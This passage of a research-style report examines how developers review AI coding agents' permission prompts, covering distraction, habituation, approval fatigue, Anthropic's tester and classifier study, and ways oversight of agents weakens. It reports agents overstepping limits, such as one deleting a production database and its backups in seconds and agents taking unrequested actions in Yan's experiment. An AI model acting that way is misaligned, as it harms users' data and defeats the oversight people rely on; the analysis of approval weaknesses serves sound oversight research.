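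Distraction doesn't always make people worse at security tasks. Kaczmarek, Kobsa and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Visual Noise on The Completion of Security Critical Tasks*, played unexpected sounds while people carried out such a task, and found that the sounds lowered the failure rate without affecting how long people took. In a 2017 experiment on pairing two Bluetooth devices, reported in *Lights, Camera, Action!*, visual distractions made people take longer. *Lights, Camera, Action!* also proposed a follow-up with mismatched numbers on the two devices, which would test whether distracted people approve a pairing they should refuse.

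These results contradict the first experiment of Jenkins and colleagues less directly than they might seem to. A sudden noise may make people more alert, and it gives them nothing to remember, whereas the seven-digit code took up memory the whole time the warning was visible. If memory is the reason people judge prompts worse, a developer could still judge a prompt well in a noisy office, but not while keeping a half-solved bug in mind, even in a silent room.

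### Would developers do better?

People working on code are also subject to dual-task interference. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study by Shaft and Vessey in which understanding software and modifying it interfered with each other. But developers differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make the effect smaller, and perhaps in one way that makes it more dangerous.

The obvious difference is expertise. An experienced developer has seen commands like `migrate reset` many times and may recognise the danger with almost no effort, whereas the participants in the scanner were consulting a list they had only just learned. Well-practised knowledge is probably easier to use under pressure. But knowledge alone didn't prevent mistakes, since the participants all had a perfect score on the quiz and still answered more than a fifth of the interrupted warnings wrongly. A database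 prompt can also depend on a fact that general expertise doesn't cover, such as which of two similar addresses belongs to production this month.

Williams and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more aware of scam techniques accepted fewer of the imitation messages in the questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.36. During the memory task, the correlation was −0.15 and not significant. This fits the idea that knowledge helps less when people are busy, but the study relied on students' ratings of their own awareness, and with 87 students the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

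A developer also has something to lose. In both experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, a bad answer harmed nobody, and participants received $25 in the scanner and $1 online. Someone whose customers depend on the orders table should care more. How much that helps depends on whether they set their other task aside, which the participants could not do. Participants in the scanner had about seven seconds and had to keep the code in memory. A developer can usually write down where they had got to with the bug, forget about it for a minute and look up the address. Under the capacity-sharing model, this frees capacity for the prompt, and under the bottleneck model, the prompt no longer has to wait for the other task. In either case, a developer who stops to think should be able to answer about as well as someone with no other task.

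A developer who is still thinking about the bug may not realise that this prompt deserves the effort, even if they have a stake in the outcome. Bila had plenty to lose and went ahead with the Prisma reset anyway, apparently without an unrelated task competing for attention.

It also matters whether the prompt interrupts anything. A developer who is watching the agent work is much like the participants who were waiting for a page to load, and probably has the necessary facts in mind. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, reports that people find an interruption less disruptive when it is highly relevant to their current task. This developer may well judge the prompt better too, though feeling less disrupted doesn't guarantee that. The laboratory results apply more naturally to the developer who has left the agent running and moved on to the rounding bug.

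That developer also has a reason to respond that the participants in the online experiment lacked, because the agent won't continue without an answer. Ignored prompts should therefore be less common than the table suggests. But the developer's incentive is mostly to approve. Approving the reset takes one click and gets the agent moving again. Refusing it may mean reading the drift message, working out what the agent should do instead and explaining that to it, which takes the developer further away from the bug. In the scanner, accepting and rejecting a warning took the same effort and led to the same next screen. If interrupted developers make as many mistakes as those participants did, a larger share of their mistakes could well be approvals.

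## Why would someone approve or dismiss a request unrelated to what they are doing?

Someone busy with other work may approve a background agent's request because it is holding up a result they want, ignore it because nothing forces them to answer, or examine it more closely because it seems odd. Studies of phone apps and surveys of developers give some support to all three, but there seems to be no study of how well people judge an agent's database request while they work on something else. Suspicion seems the least dependable of these reactions, since people approve many requests that should surprise them.

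### The same reset, watched and unwatched

Suppose the web shop's developer watches the terminal while the agent adds the delivery-note column. They see Prisma's drift message and the database's address. When the agent asks to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, they know that the reset is meant to clear the drift, that the column doesn't exist yet, and that nothing has been lost. They may also notice that the address belongs to production. The facts they need are on the screen, though they could still make the wrong decision, as Bila did after reading a plain warning.

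Suppose instead that the developer started the agent forty minutes ago and is now reviewing a colleague's code for a mobile app. A notification shows the same command with buttons to approve or refuse. The drift message appeared after they stopped watching, so they don't know why a reset would be needed. They don't know whether the column exists yet, or whether the agent has switched to a test copy. The command doesn't name a database, so they can't tell which environment it would affect.

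They will probably fill these gaps with guesses, which may be based on the wrong project. If they reset the mobile app's test database several times a day, a reset sounds routine. They also remember asking the web-shop agent for something harmless, and may assume the reset is a step towards it.

The developer never saw the drift message, so even if they put the review aside and think hard about the notification, they won't know why the agent asked for a reset. To find out, they have to open the session and read back through it, which might take a few minutes, while approving takes a second. This problem differs from dual-task interference, in which the person knows the relevant fact but fails to use it.

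### Three predictions

A developer might approve the request because the agent has stopped, they want the column, and approving takes less effort than refusing. Approval is probably more likely the more they want the column.

The developer may well close or ignore the notification if the code review carries on either way. In the Chrome experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, most people ignored a message that interrupted them. But that message didn't hold up anything they wanted, so applying the result to agents is an inference.

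Whether an unrelated request makes a developer suspicious depends on what surprises them. Someone reviewing a mobile app doesn't expect any prompt at that moment, but the timing doesn't show whether the command is dangerous. Someone watching the migration who expects a new column and gets a request to reset the database has a useful clue, provided they remember what they asked for and have some idea of what it should involve. A developer who is working on something else may therefore be more surprised by the interruption and less surprised by the command. This is reasoning rather than a finding, and the studies below mostly measure surprise at the request itself.

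### App permissions at launch and at the moment of use

Designers of phone apps also have to choose when to ask for permission. An app that needs the camera can request access when it opens or when the person taps the button to take a photo. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) compared these two timings, with and without a stated reason for the request.

The researchers recruited 473 people through Mechanical Turk and built interactive mock-ups of 30 real apps, each in four versions. The versions varied in whether the app asked for a permission at launch or at the moment of use, and whether it first showed a sentence explaining what it would do with the access, such as find nearby bus stops. Each participant clicked through four different apps, one in each version, in random order. Participants had a goal for each app, such as holding a conference call with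 colleagues, and afterward said whether they would grant the permission. The analysis covers 1,824 requests.

| When the app asked | Granted without a reason | Granted with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 74% | 89% |
| At the moment of use | 81% | 92% |

The paper reports the 74% and 92% figures, which are model estimates with other factors held constant. The other two figures follow from its odds ratios, 1.48 for asking at the moment of use and 2.73 for giving a reason.

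The people with the least context granted the fewest requests, though about three-quarters of them still said yes. Their lower approval rate is mildly reassuring for databases, since it suggests that some people refuse when they don't understand a request.

Participants also rated how well informed their decision was on a seven-point scale. Giving a reason at launch raised the rating by 0.66, asking at the moment of use without a reason raised it by 0.30, and doing both raised it by 0.59. So once the app gave a reason, asking later didn't make people feel any better informed, but it still made them more likely to grant the permission. This fits the prediction that people approve requests that block something they want, because someone who has just tapped the photo button wants the photo. Elbitar and colleagues didn't test that motive, but they conclude that asking at the moment of use mainly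 benefits the app's developer.

The experiment counted grants and didn't score any answer as right or wrong. The researchers also used only reasonable explanations, which they chose after running each app and checking its code. So the results can't show whether a reason helps people refuse a harmful request. Giving a reason might just make people approve more of everything. With an agent, the program requesting permission to run the command would usually also supply the reason, and Grigorev found his agent's reason for `terraform destroy` convincing.

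The participants in this experiment also had no other job to do. Even the request at launch came from an app the participant had just opened for a purpose. A developer who gets a notification about the web shop while reviewing a mobile app has less context for a decision than any of these participants had.

For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded how 1,719 people in ten countries and regions responded to permission requests on their own Android phones over 30 days. A research app ran in the background. The participants made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests. After some decisions, the researchers used the app to ask them why.

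People most often said they granted a permission because they wanted to use a feature that needed it (37% of grants). For another 25% of grants, they said they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. These answers support the approval prediction fairly directly. People less often said they just wanted the permission screen to go away, though someone who approved by reflex might not know or admit it.

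The most common reason people gave for refusing, at 27% of refusals, was that they could always grant the permission later. This is close to dismissal, because the person loses little by putting off the decision. A developer could refuse a database reset for the same reason if they knew the agent would wait or ask again. If refusing ended the run and threw away an hour's work, they would have a reason to approve the reset.

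Cao and colleagues also report that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. These figures leave out people who read an app's explanation and pressed "Not now", because the app then never made the official request. The researchers found 540 such cases, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded grant or refusal. If the 7.1% refers to those 1,804, counting the 540 as refusals would raise the rate to about 28%, well above the rate without explanations. The experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, which varied the explanation deliberately, is therefore much better evidence than this comparison that explanations increase approval.

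### Does surprise make people careful?

Surprise seems to make people refuse more often. Cao and colleagues asked participants, just after a decision, whether they had expected the request. Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of the ones they had. This is the best support for the suspicion prediction, and it comes from real decisions. But participants still granted nearly three-quarters of the requests they hadn't expected.

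The gap may also be too large, because someone who has just refused a request might be more inclined to call it unexpected. Cao and colleagues also asked people, when they installed an app, which permissions they thought it would need. With these answers, given before any decision, the gap was much smaller: people refused 14.2% of unexpected requests and 10.2% of expected ones. But it could also be smaller because people learn what to expect from an app by using it, and they had only just installed this one.

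Developers also say they are suspicious of requests that don't fit the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

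In these questions, "the task" means the task the person gave the agent, not whatever they are doing when the prompt arrives. A developer absorbed in the mobile app has to recall the web-shop task before they can see that a reset doesn't fit it. Prisma also presents a reset as a fix for the drift that blocked the migration, so even a developer who recalls the task may decide the request fits.

The answers are also self-reports, and some of the same practitioners described behaving quite differently. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". In the survey, 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee didn't expect.

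*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing suspicion. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions with email, payments, files and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group approved or refused each action separately, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

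Participants in the third group mostly chose "ask", so they were prompted about most of the off-task actions. In that group, 148 off-task actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. The group set 140 rules at four per person, which implies 35 people and 245 off-task actions, so about 60% of those actions went ahead. The group that judged every action separately blocked 20 percentage points more, but roughly 40% still went ahead.

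Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, yet they let through many actions that nobody had requested. They weren't developers, though, and approving an unwanted email in a simulation has no real consequences. Some may have thought an extra action was helpful, which is reasonable for an email but much less so for a reset of the orders database. Still, a design that relies on people noticing out-of-place requests would need better evidence than this study provides.

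### Sign-ins that the person didn't start

Signing in to a work account often takes a password and then approval through an app on the person's phone, a process called multifactor authentication (MFA). Anyone who has stolen the password can trigger the approval request, so it may reach the account's owner during dinner, and some people approve it even though they didn't start the sign-in.

CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns about MFA fatigue, in which attackers send someone one login request after another until the person approves one. A background agent's request is similar in that it also arrives out of context and the person can settle it with one tap. The approvals attackers get show that people sometimes approve a request they have no reason to approve. But because the attack involves repeated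 requests, it doesn't show how often people would approve a single out-of-context request.

Number matching makes it harder to give such an approval by reflex. The sign-in screen displays a short number, which the person has to enter in the phone app instead of just tapping a button. Someone who didn't start the sign-in has no screen to copy the number from. Digital Watch's summary of the guidance, *CISA released guidelines to tackle phishing-resistant and number matching in multifactor authentication*, describes the requirement as access to the login screen. The method ties approval to an action the person began, and it works even if they are tired or thinking about something else.

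CISA (2022) recommends number matching as a stopgap for organisations that use phone approvals and can't yet adopt a sign-in method that resists phishing. Phishing here means tricking someone into logging in to a fake website, and that person believes they started the sign-in. In its general advice on MFA, CISA urges organisations to plan a move to FIDO, a standard that blocks logins on fake sites.

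A refused request may still need investigating. In multifactor authentication, the password check comes first, so an unexpected request may mean that somebody else has the password. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from Western Australia's government security centre, repeats CISA's recommendation that people report the requests they deny and that security staff investigate them. By analogy, a developer who refuses a database reset should probably find out why the agent requested it, since the agent may try to get the same result another way.

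Number matching is less suited to agent requests than to sign-ins. Someone approving a sign-in mainly needs to know whether they started it, and can reject it if they didn't. The web-shop developer did start the agent, so that check wouldn't stop them from approving a request that would delete every order. A tool could display a number in the agent's session and require it for any approval given by phone. The developer would then have to open the session, where the drift message and the address are. That would prevent a one-tap approval from the dinner table, but it would prove only that they had opened the session.

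### Supervising several agents at once

Developers who run several agents are often in the position of the one reviewing the mobile app. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly run AI coding sessions side by side. Eight usually ran three at once. Participants typically started another session because they were waiting for the first to finish.

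All 14 developers reported that coordinating and monitoring the agent sessions took effort. They missed requests for clarification and errors more often than other signals, although both needed an immediate response. Some occasionally discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had answered. One, after concentrating on a second window, couldn't remember or find what they had told the agent in the first. This is direct evidence that developers lose the context of their own tasks. It supports only a weak form of the prediction that people dismiss unrelated requests, because many of these developers hadn't decided to ignore anything.

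An unnoticed request can still end in a hasty approval. Two interviewees linked late discovery to lost productivity, and one called it "wasting my agent's time". Suppose the web-shop agent has waited half an hour by the time the developer finds its request. The developer now wants the column more but remembers less about it, and might well approve the reset to make up for lost time. No interviewee described such an approval, so this is a guess.

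Long and colleagues also built a dashboard that shows which sessions need attention, summarises what each agent has done and links to its terminal. In a test with 16 developers, people with the dashboard completed short coding tickets at a 63% higher rate and switched context less. But they didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. Helping people notice a request apparently doesn't do much to help them act on it. The test didn't measure approvals of risky commands, so we don't know whether the summaries would help someone spot a bad command.

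Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding for 58% of them, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. But 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For each type, including changes to deployment, infrastructure, database or production settings, between 21% and 36% of respondents often did this.

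Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that requests may get the least scrutiny where developers delegate the most. If so, the people most likely to be busy with something else when the reset request arrives are also the least likely to read it closely. Respondents weren't asked what they were doing when they approved something, and a relaxed attitude to risk, rather than distraction, could explain both habits.

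These developers may also start to get prompts less often, and in places away from the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A longer gap gives a developer more time to get absorbed in something else. The article also describes a prototype by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. It passed each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90%, and sent anything sensitive to the chat service Slack for a person to review. He shelved it when auto mode arrived, and the article has no figures on how well people judged the requests in Slack.

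No published study seems to cover agent approvals given in a chat channel or on a phone. A phone would probably make all the gaps worse, because people could tap approve on a screen too small to show an hour of terminal output. A shared channel might help if a colleague recognizes the production address and catches the reset, but it might hurt if everyone assumes that whoever started the agent has checked the request.

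Another engineer in Vorwerck's article, who works at the payroll company Gusto, goes back to the terminal for his riskiest work. He normally lets auto mode run, but when a session touches production infrastructure, he turns it off and checks each tool call himself. If the web shop's developer did the same, they would see the drift message when it appeared, but the mobile app's review would have to wait.

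## What happens to people's checking as prompts accumulate?

A developer who turns off auto mode for production work, like the engineer at Gusto, can see every command before it runs but has to answer far more prompts. People probably check each prompt less carefully as the number grows. In a three-week experiment with app permissions, students refused 87% of risky requests at the start and 55% at the end. In Anthropic's study of coding prompts, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The app experiment is better evidence of a decline because it followed the same people over time. The coding study is closer to database work, but its testers approved most dangerous commands even early on, so the number of prompts doesn't fully explain why they approved them.

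### A quiet moment at the fiftieth prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Suppose the web shop's developer watches the terminal while the agent adds the delivery-note column. The agent asks to edit a file, run a test and list a folder, and the developer reads the first few requests in full. By the fiftieth, they click to approve as soon as they recognise the box. If that prompt is for `prisma migrate reset --force`, they check it less carefully than they would have if it had come first, even though they have had no interruptions or other work.

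In the scanner experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, waiting until people had finished a task removed most of the extra errors. The developer at the terminal has no other task to finish, so better timing can't remove the problem.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from psychology. When someone first sees a warning, they form a mental model of it. The brain automatically compares each later warning with that model, and if the two look alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself. The developer looked at the reset prompt but relied mostly on their mental model of earlier prompts.

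Checking can also decline for reasons other than habituation. A tired person does everything worse, including answering kinds of prompts they have never seen before. Someone who has answered fifty harmless prompts also has evidence that the next one will be harmless, so it may be sensible to read it less closely. The term "approval fatigue" covers all three causes of the decline in checking when a person must answer many prompts. A new design might counter habituation and a break might counter tiredness, but if almost every prompt is harmless, people will still have a reason to read less closely.

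### Warnings repeated over days and weeks

Most older studies of habituation to security warnings took place in a single session. In seven of the eleven that Vance and colleagues review, the researchers inferred habituation without measuring it, for example from people ignoring a warning and saying they had seen it before. Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day they rated the severity of 40 different warnings, each of which appeared four times among pictures of ordinary software. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also fell as warnings repeated within a session. The researchers mixed in new pictures, which let them separate the effect of repetition from tiredness.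 Attention partly recovered overnight. But the experiment measured attention rather than decisions, and participants saw 160 warnings in 15 minutes, which nobody does at work.

The field experiment measured the decisions of 102 students over three weeks. Each weekday, they visited an app store on their own Android phones, chose three of ten little-known apps, and installed and ranked them. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the app's permissions. The instructions named four permissions that the students should never accept, such as deleting their photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these before starting. They believed that the store was independent of the researchers, so as far as they knew, a bad app could harm their phones. They saw about five warnings a day, about a third of which included a forbidden permission.

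Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the refusal rate for forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 55%. It fell less, from 87% to 76%, among students whose warnings varied in design and animation.

The 21-point gap between the two groups at the end is good evidence that habituation caused a large part of the decline. The quiz rules out ignorance as the main cause. Students may have learned to worry less after accepting a forbidden permission and losing no photos, and they may have grown bored with a task they were doing for course credit and up to $40. But both groups had the same experiences and rewards, so neither explanation accounts for the gap.

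In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, 50 more unchanging warnings cut the odds of a refusal to about a quarter of their previous level, while 50 more changing warnings cut them to a little over half. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, although this estimate only just passed a one-sided significance test. The students had a night's rest after every five warnings or so. Anthropic says its coding prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, so a night's rest would have a much larger decline to reverse.

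### Does changing the look of a prompt help?

Changing the look of a warning clearly helped in the app store, at least for three weeks. Part of the benefit may depend on having many designs, since the researchers made 16 and switched each student to a new set of four every four days. It is unknown whether anyone would still notice the changes after a year of daily use.

The bigger limitation for database prompts is that changing a prompt's appearance adds no information. The students were searching a short list for four phrases they had memorised, so looking at the warning was most of what they had to do. A developer who reads `prisma migrate reset --force` attentively still can't tell from the command which database it will empty. And if harmless requests also jiggle and turn red, the developer can't tell from the design that the reset is the one to read.

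*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of changing a dialog to direct people to the information they need. Some changes were purely visual, and others briefly blocked the risky choice so that people had a reason to read the text first. Vance and colleagues report that, in this research, only 14% of people immediately noticed when the text changed after a rapid run of identical dialogs. This result applies fairly directly to agents, because an agent's reset request also puts new text in a familiar dialog. In a follow-up experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third of what it had been.

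Vance and colleagues also list an experiment in which the option buttons appeared in random positions, and people ignored the warning less often in risky situations. Random positions might stop a developer from clicking "yes" by muscle memory. They would also annoy developers on every harmless request, and an annoyed developer may turn the prompts off.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

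The only large study of repeated prompts from a coding agent comes from Anthropic, which makes the agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's August 2026 announcement, describes an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

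Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode's permission classifier on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

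| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier refused would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. People might do better if they had only a few requests to review, because these testers were also answering all the ordinary prompts.

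With this many testers, chance is a minor concern, since the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is roughly 12% to 16%. A bigger concern is whether the testers behaved as developers do with their own databases.

### Why did the testers approve so much?

These testers had nothing of their own at risk and could reasonably think that no command in a disposable environment would hurt anyone, whereas a developer who approves the reset of the orders table may lose their customers' data. Some of the 910 approvals may have been deliberate judgments of that kind. The testers also had work to finish, and a refusal would probably have slowed them down. But people who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual, which would make 13.6% too high.

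It is also unclear how well the testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the article's text and describes them as paid developers in a chart caption. It doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 116 misses could come from just one or two of them.

Uninformative prompts may be part of the reason people check poorly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the reader less information than other common formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but lets the agent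 run whatever the script contains. People could easily approve such a request even if they were well rested and it was their first prompt of the day.

Anthropic gives the catch rates but not how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless prompts in the same sessions. Without that, a catch rate is hard to judge, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate figure from March for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, so it wasn't blocking everything.

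But the March article also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that on one benchmark 62.7% of dangerous tasks still ended in harm with Claude Code's classifier in place. The 89% applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, so the gap between people and the classifier may be smaller for subtler ones.

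Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify changing the default. The study also reflects badly on Anthropic's manual prompts, which had been the default until then. Still, the 13.6% figure would be more convincing if an outside group had designed the test and published the commands.

### Did checking really fall during the session?

Anthropic reports that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prior prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation, but differences between the testers could also explain it. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when that command appeared.

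If the dangerous prompt appeared after a fixed time, such as 40 minutes, testers who approved everything without reading would have answered more prompts by then than testers who read each one. The group with 50 or more prior prompts would then contain more of the hasty testers, so its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's checking had changed during the session. This objection mostly disappears if the study did choose the prompt's position at random. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of either group, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the 5% is.

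The app-store experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the same students met forbidden permissions repeatedly. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% cuts the odds to about a quarter, which is also what the app-store model implies for 50 unchanging warnings. This may well be a coincidence, since the students saw their warnings over weeks and the testers saw theirs in one session. Still, the match makes it easier to believe that the testers' decline was real.

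The two studies differ much more in where people started. The students began by refusing 87% of forbidden permissions, and the testers began at about 17%. If every tester had checked as well as those who met the dangerous command early, about five in six would still have approved it. The number of prompts in the session therefore explains only a small part of the overall failure. Some testers may have already formed a habit of approving in earlier work with agents, which the study couldn't detect. But the low stakes and the hard-to-read prompts seem at least as likely to matter, and limiting a developer to ten prompts a day wouldn't fix either.

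No independent group seems to have repeated the tester study. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, and points out that the classifier still misses 11%. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads, but not of the tester study.

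In Yan's experiment, which wasn't a replication, participants who judged every action separately refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet in 22 of 34 cases. But they had only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and no other work, and they averaged about eight seconds per prompt. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily a clearly dangerous one, and most participants were happy for the agent to phone the airport. Even so, people can evidently do much better than 13.6% under easier conditions.

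Dangerous or unwanted requests were also much more common in the studies where people did well. They made up about a third of the warnings in the app store and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one. People may check more carefully when they keep finding problems. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this, but if it is true, people would check real agent prompts least carefully, because almost none of them are dangerous.

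### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. One of Anthropic's examples of production-level harm is deleting rows from a production database. Production-level or worse harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

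Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers work with real stakes, but people chose their own mode. If many developers turn auto mode off for production work, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will include more work that could do production-level harm, and will look worse even if people and the classifier check equally well. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

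Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions on high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate unless developers who know the stakes check more carefully than the testers did. That is a reasonable assumption, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves out

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure in the March article was 93%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. They may, but the approval rate alone is very weak evidence that they do.

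Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 20 are dangerous. (The 20 is assumed because nobody has published the real number.) A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 9,980, for an approval rate of 99.8%. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% refuses about 3 of the dangerous requests and approves about 17. Both reviewers can have an approval rate of 97% if they also refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because the command is slow or they have changed their mind.

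| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 20) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,980) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Catches everything, also refuses some harmless requests | 20 | 280 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6%, also refuses some harmless requests | about 3 | about 297 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so the approval rate depends mostly on how often people refuse harmless requests and hardly at all on how well they catch dangerous ones. The approval rate would prove that dangerous requests were getting through only if more than 3% of all requests were dangerous. A company therefore can't check its own reviewers by counting their approvals. It would have to plant some dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, or search past requests for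 ones that reviewers should have refused.

After 50 or more prompts, people in the tester study refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of permission requests that users refuse in general. The two figures come from different people in different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the testers also refused about 3% of harmless prompts, they had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones.

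Developers' own accounts also suggest that some approvals are reflexive. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For example, a developer might approve fifty requests because they were tired, and a tool that learned from those approvals might then stop asking.

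Being generally careful doesn't seem to protect against this. Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. With 203 respondents, the survey could have missed a modest difference. But reviewing code is a separate job from reviewing actions, and a reset of the orders table wouldn't appear in the code.

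### Why people reject more plans

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since people see too few plans to get used to them as they do to prompts.

But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. The web shop's developer might read "add a delivery-note column to the orders table" and realise that they want the notes stored with each customer instead, even though the plan was safe. Rejecting a plan is also easy because no work has started yet, whereas refusing a command halfway through a migration leaves the migration unfinished. If asking for a revision counts as a rejection, then some of the 39% are just part of deciding what to build.

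The rejection rate doesn't show that people are thirteen times better at reviewing plans. Like the approval rate, it doesn't measure how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans people approved. No study seems to have made a fair comparison by hiding the same database reset in a plan for some developers and in a command prompt for others, then counting how many in each group refused it.

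### When people turn the prompts off

People who are tired of prompts can also stop them from appearing. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad. Many let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything, including a script that deletes every table. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

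According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users accept the risk of letting an agent act without prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Of the 290 reports the paper examines, 80 involved users who had done this, compared with 31 that involved uninformative prompts. Grigorev and 강해수 were both running their agents without prompts.

The 13.6% catch rate leaves out these users, who see no prompts and so can't catch anything through them. They may still supervise the agent in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well for code, where a developer can undo a bad edit after noticing it. But at PocketOS, the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds,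 too fast for almost anyone to step in.

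## At what moment should an agent ask?

An agent should ask just before an action that nobody can undo. If nothing urgent depends on the answer, it should wait to ask until the person reaches a break in their work, up to a fixed time limit. Steps that are easy to redo need fewer checks, and the best places for those checks depend mostly on how often the agent gets a step wrong. In an experiment with 48 people, checks at calculated points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. No study seems to have tested when to ask about destructive database commands, so the advice on those commands rests on reasoning and findings from other settings.

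### How people find and repair an agent's mistakes

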